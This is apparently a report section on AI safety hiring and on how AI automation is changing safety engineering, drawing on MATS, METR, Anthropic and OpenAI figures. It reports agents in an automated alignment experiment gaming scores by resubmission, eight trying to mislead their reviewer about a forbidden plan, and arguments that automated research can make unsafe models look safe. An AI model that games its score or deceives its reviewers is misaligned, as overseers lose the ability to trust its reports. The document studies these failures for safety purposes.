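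An earlier estimate by mentors was lower. After the winter 2023–24 round, they thought 41% of the fellows they assessed could get a job offer from an AI safety team within a year, according to MATS. Some fellows continue their research before looking for a job, and about 80% of those who apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months get one, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*.

These figures don't show how much difference a fellowship makes, because people good enough to win a place might have found safety work anyway. A programme could measure the effect by comparing fellows with applicants who only just missed a place. The available evidence is what former fellows believe. In a voluntary survey by MATS in 2025, 32 of the 123 respondents credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with useful connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Fellowships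 seem to help partly by teaching people and partly by giving them evidence that employers trust. Successful alumni were probably more likely to reply, so the survey may exaggerate both benefits.

### Tests and work trials

Employers who don't know an applicant can test them. METR's process usually includes some combination of a coding test, take-home tasks, interviews, and a work trial of about two days at its office, according to METR's *Careers*. It pays for work tests and trials where visa and other rules allow, and covers travel. Paying makes long tests fairer, although someone with a full-time job or young children may still struggle to find the time.

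A coding test can predict which applicants will be selected without predicting who will do good research. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* examined three rounds in which applicants took the same commercial test. A randomly chosen successful applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70–78% of the time. But among the fellows who took part, the correlation between test scores and mentors' later ratings was between −0.18 and 0.02. MATS concluded that it should drop the test or give it less weight.

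Coding ability may still matter despite this result. Mentors rated only the people MATS had admitted, and those with low coding scores probably got in because of other strengths, such as better research skills, which could hide a real benefit from coding. Each comparison also covered only 57 to 71 fellows, so a modest correlation could have gone unnoticed. The test might still be useful for rejecting people who cannot program, even if it cannot find the best researcher among those who can.

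MATS also tries to measure research taste. In an exercise described in *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, 393 applicants judged an imaginary research direction. Mentors ranked 47% of the top group, compared with 12% of those who fell below expectations. But mentors seem to have known the results. The 24 applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI scored about as well as the top group, yet mentors ranked only three of them. The exercise may therefore have influenced the mentors' choices instead of independently predicting them, and nobody yet knows whether it identifies people who do better research.

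Watching someone work is probably more reliable than any single test, but employers disagree about how long it takes. Some told MATS that a three-month fellowship is too short to show who can work independently and who does well only under close supervision. Others suggested four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates but leave little time to finish any research. Shorter trials would suit an employer that mainly wants to find unknown talent, while longer ones would give more confidence in each hire.

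Applicants can spend a lot of time in total even when each test is short. If 500 people each spend four hours applying for one post, they spend 2,000 hours altogether, and the person hired accounts for only four of them. An employer can reduce the waste by starting with a short test and asking only the strongest candidates to do a longer one.

### Is the field too closed to outsiders?

Critics think supervision explains only part of the problem. They argue that AI safety organisations prefer people from their own community, ignore hiring methods that work in older industries, and often do not know what job they are hiring for. Some of the experienced applicants interviewed in 2026 had seen advertisements that combined several unrelated jobs or used titles that nobody outside the field would recognise. One took a work test that tested a different skill from the one in the job description.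 Some employers also judged applicants' commitment by whether they had attended the right events or knew the community's vocabulary.

Several people told a public health specialist with more than 20 years' experience that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety. The specialist replied that public health workers often have to act on new problems with too little information. An employer that rejects a whole profession because of a generalization like this will miss some good candidates, even if it has few supervisors.

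Defenders reply that background knowledge matters and takes time to acquire. Some hiring managers believed that an experienced professional could learn enough about AI safety within weeks for most management and operations jobs. Someone who had run a small AI safety organisation doubted this, because the learning would take a lot of individual mentoring. They also argued that an employee who does not understand the field's strategic disagreements may do one job well but be hard to promote. They acknowledged that this argument applies more to a head of research than to an accountant.

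Technical employers may be less closed than the critics suggest. Someone involved in METR's hiring said that only two or three of its current staff had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining. A critic replied that about half the people on the staff list had been around the field for four to eight years, working on projects or looking for them. Both could be right, because an employer can recruit people from other jobs and still find most of them through its own social circle.

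MATS says it looks for people whom traditional routes overlook, including technical researchers without experience in machine learning. But in summer 2026 it gave less weight to experience in distant fields, which made it harder for such people to reach a mentor. That may be reasonable when participants have only 12 weeks to produce research.

The shortage of supervisors is a good reason to hire carefully, but it does not justify vague job descriptions or tests of the wrong skill. Employers could fix both without finding more senior researchers. Explaining rejections takes more time when there are hundreds of applicants, but at least one organisation has tried giving the same feedback to everyone it rejected at a particular stage.

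## How is AI changing the job?

AI systems now do much of the routine work that safety teams used to give to newcomers, including writing experiment code, inventing test cases, scoring transcripts and running audits. People still choose the questions, judge whether a result is real and decide whether to release a model. In late 2025, employers expected this automation to reduce demand for junior engineers, but the evidence from 2026 doesn't yet show whether they were right.

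### What AI does and what people still do

A coding agent can now write the program for a test of how often a model flatters its users, and other models can invent the conversations and score the replies. The engineer still has to decide whether the conversations resemble real ones, check the scores and rule out other explanations for the results. For example, a new version of the model might seem to flatter less only because it writes longer answers, which the scoring model rates more favourably.

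AI systems also carry out investigations that no team of people would have time for. The AI investigator in *AuditBench* made 11,648 attempts to find hidden flaws, and Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts when Anthropic searched for further cybersecurity incidents. But people chose the flaws, decided what to search for and interpreted the results.

The same division appears in ordinary programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

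OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to pause or deploy a model. The company hopes to have an automated researcher working under human supervision by March 2028.

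AI systems are also getting better at choosing the next step in research. In an experiment at Anthropic, Claude proposed the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Choosing the next step is easier than choosing the project, but research engineers spend much of their day deciding on next steps.

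### How much of the work does AI do?

Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's October securities filing. The Next Web had reported 80% earlier in the year. These figures don't measure who decided what the code should do. For example, an engineer may decide what a test should check, describe it in two sentences, and approve the 500 lines that come back.

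Anthropic's staff also added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated that coding agents had at least doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that each line of code was as good and as concise as before 2025. If agents use twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold rise in code represents only a fourfold rise in work done. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the estimate.

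Anthropic has also estimated that Claude led 26% of its research in August 2026, up from 1% in March, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Anthropic had its own models rate the work on a scale from the non-profit Epoch AI. "Led" means that Claude went beyond collaborating with people but still worked under their supervision. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the research, and none of the work was fully autonomous.

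The estimate covers all of Anthropic's AI research and development, so the share for safety work alone could be higher or lower. The estimate also depends on how well the company's models assess their own contribution. Anthropic promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor such figures.

For an outside assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's work, METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

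Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind these estimates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that, to avoid helping other developers, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The assessment supports the view that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but a doubled pace on well-defined tasks doesn't mean safety engineers get twice as much done.

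### Can AI do alignment research?

The best recent test gave AI systems a common task in alignment engineering, finding training that removes a known fault. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten faults, such as flattering users, lying under pressure and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to remove it from a small open model.

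Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. A monitor then checked the code. If the code passed, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program tested the result. The agents could see one another's findings and scores, but could not use test questions as training data or copy answers from a more capable model.

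Three to five tests measured each fault. On each one, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A method that raised a score from 60% to 80% would close half the gap. The researchers combined the shares from each test with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A method that closed 64% of the gap on one test and none on another scored zero overall, so agents couldn't succeed by improving on only one test. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

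For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults. Each person had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human proposal both improved the combined score and passed the check for damage.

The agents were also cheap to run, at about $4 an hour each, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, excluding the cost of the computers that trained the models, while one person working for eight hours would cost $1,200.

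But the contest favoured the agents, because they could try a method, see its score and improve it, while each person had to submit a proposal without testing it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the contest as a direct comparison. It shows that a cheap automated search can find better methods than an experienced person's first idea, but not that the agents are better researchers.

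The improvements carried over to other settings. For all ten faults, the agents' highest-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had not been told about. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced nearly all the faults in longer conversations with an automated auditor. But when agents worked towards only one test, the gains did not carry over. Much of the success therefore came from people choosing a varied set of tests.

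The methods often left much of the fault in place. In additional runs on flattery, the full system closed between 23% and 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also tried a task closer to a company's real work. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual programme. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had produced about 2,400 training examples that raised the early version's score on an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of audit to guide its search, and the audit covered only the ten faults, so the model it trained may have been further behind the released version in other respects.

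An earlier experiment shows why a test on a production model matters. In April 2026, Anthropic asked nine Claude agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, which imitates people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days for about $18,000, according to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the gain disappeared when Anthropic tried the method on a production model.

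### Why checking becomes the scarce skill

The agents in both experiments had a score to improve, but much of alignment research has none, because researchers can't release a possibly dangerous model to see what it does. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and then judge how well a good result predicts the model's behaviour elsewhere.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that automated research could make a dangerous model look safe even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. One of its arguments concerns training on human approval. Suppose reviewers notice nine in ten of an agent's mistakes, and training removes the kinds they notice. The agent then makes far fewer mistakes, but reviewers miss most of those that remain, so its reports become more convincing faster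 than they become correct.

Agents may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming. A reviewer who checked only the questions and scores would miss the problem.

Using more AI reviewers helps less than it appears to, because extra reviewers add little if they make the same mistakes as the others. Copies of one model share their training and miss many of the same problems.

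This is a particular problem when the model that engineers are studying also helps to judge the study. METR faced it when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts from an attack in which copies of Sol had taken part. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, checked the code and confirmed suspected cases of cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, but eight had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. The researchers reported no methods from those 39 attempts. Because Opus 4.8 was judging its own work, the true rate of cheating could be higher.

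Engineers can reduce the problem by using a different company's model as the reviewer, hiding some tests from the agents, planting known errors to see whether the reviewer finds them, and reading a random sample of the work themselves, but all of this takes time. Suppose an experiment used to take an engineer five days: one for planning, three for coding and one for checking. If an agent cuts the coding to a quarter of a day, the experiment takes 2.25 days, and checking rises from 20% of the engineer's time to 44%. If the agent's work needs twice as much checking, the experiment takes 3.25 days, and checking rises to 62%.

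### Will there be fewer jobs?

The employers MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 thought AI would raise the standard for engineers. Some teams at frontier companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. Senior engineers gained most from coding agents because they could recognise badly designed code and tell the agent how to improve it. Junior engineers often accepted whatever the agent produced, which led to tangled code that somebody had to rewrite.

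These employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people for technical work. They also expected to place more value on research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems.

The study of coding sessions supports part of this view. Anthropic found that Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. But the experiment on alignment faults gives some reason to doubt that all judgement will become more valuable. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the human proposals and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both sets did about equally well. When a good test already exists, an experienced person's choice of method may add little. Deciding what to test, and whether the test measures anything important, seems harder to replace.

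AI could also lead to more jobs. When experiments take less of an engineer's time, a team can investigate questions that it used to leave alone, and each answer tends to raise new ones. In the example above, the engineer's time per experiment falls from five days to 2.25. The team would need fewer people to run the same number of experiments, and would need more only if it ran over 2.2 times as many. Neev Parikh wishes the field had ten times as many people, which suggests that safety teams are not short of questions.

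A shortage of computing power could prevent that growth, because an agent can write an experiment in minutes but still needs machines to run it. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, according to Reuters. For research carried out by AI, safety's share of the computing was 12%. Anthropic considers both figures conservative, because it classed work as capability research if it helped safety and capability equally. If a safety team's computing budget doesn't grow, faster coding will mostly give its engineers more time to choose and check experiments.

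Automation also creates safety work. Reuters reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. A monitoring system screened every action before it took effect. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion actions that month, or over 21,000. Engineers have to build that system, find out which blocks were mistakes and look for harmful actions it allowed.

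The evidence from 2026 so far suggests that demand for safety engineers is growing. OpenAI found that its researchers ran more experiments as they used agents more. LinkedIn counted 91% more AI safety vacancies than a year earlier, and METR still could not find enough staff. The frontier companies kept advertising for alignment engineers while their models wrote most of the code. If AI were already replacing safety engineers faster than it created work for them, employers would probably be hiring less.

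None of this disproves the forecast about junior jobs. LinkedIn's figure doesn't separate junior from senior posts, and METR is mainly short of experienced people, so total vacancies could rise while junior ones fall. The employers' forecast also covers 2027 to 2030, so 2026 is too early to test it fully. The number of people who start their first safety engineering job each year would be better evidence than any of these figures.

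### How will newcomers learn to judge results?

Engineers have traditionally learned judgement by doing routine work. Someone who spends a week finding out why an experiment gave a strange result learns to recognise a broken experiment. Daniel Ziegler, for example, prepared for OpenAI's safety team in 2018 by rebuilding published algorithms and fixing the bugs.

AI can now do some of this work. In one benchmark, models have to reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the benchmark 15 months later. Newcomers can still reproduce results for practice, but employers have less reason to pay them for it.

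AI agents make the existing shortage of supervision harder to solve. A junior engineer's routine work used to make up for some of the time a senior colleague spent teaching. If an agent does that work for a few dollars an hour, the employer pays for the teaching and gets less in return until the junior can work independently. The junior may then leave for a competitor, so each employer has a reason to let others do the training, even though all of them will need experienced staff later.

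Faster experiments could also help newcomers learn, because they can test more hunches in the same time. They will learn little if they only read the agent's summary, so a supervisor might ask them to write down a prediction before each run and explain any surprise afterwards. Teams could also plant mistakes in finished studies and have newcomers look for them, much as researchers plant flaws in models to test auditing tools.

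Some employers told MATS Research that fellowships should give people access to shared computing clusters and large codebases, where they could practise working on a system many others use. Fellows would learn to review other people's changes, much as engineers now review code from agents. This would also take up senior engineers' time, because somebody has to tell newcomers which faults they missed.
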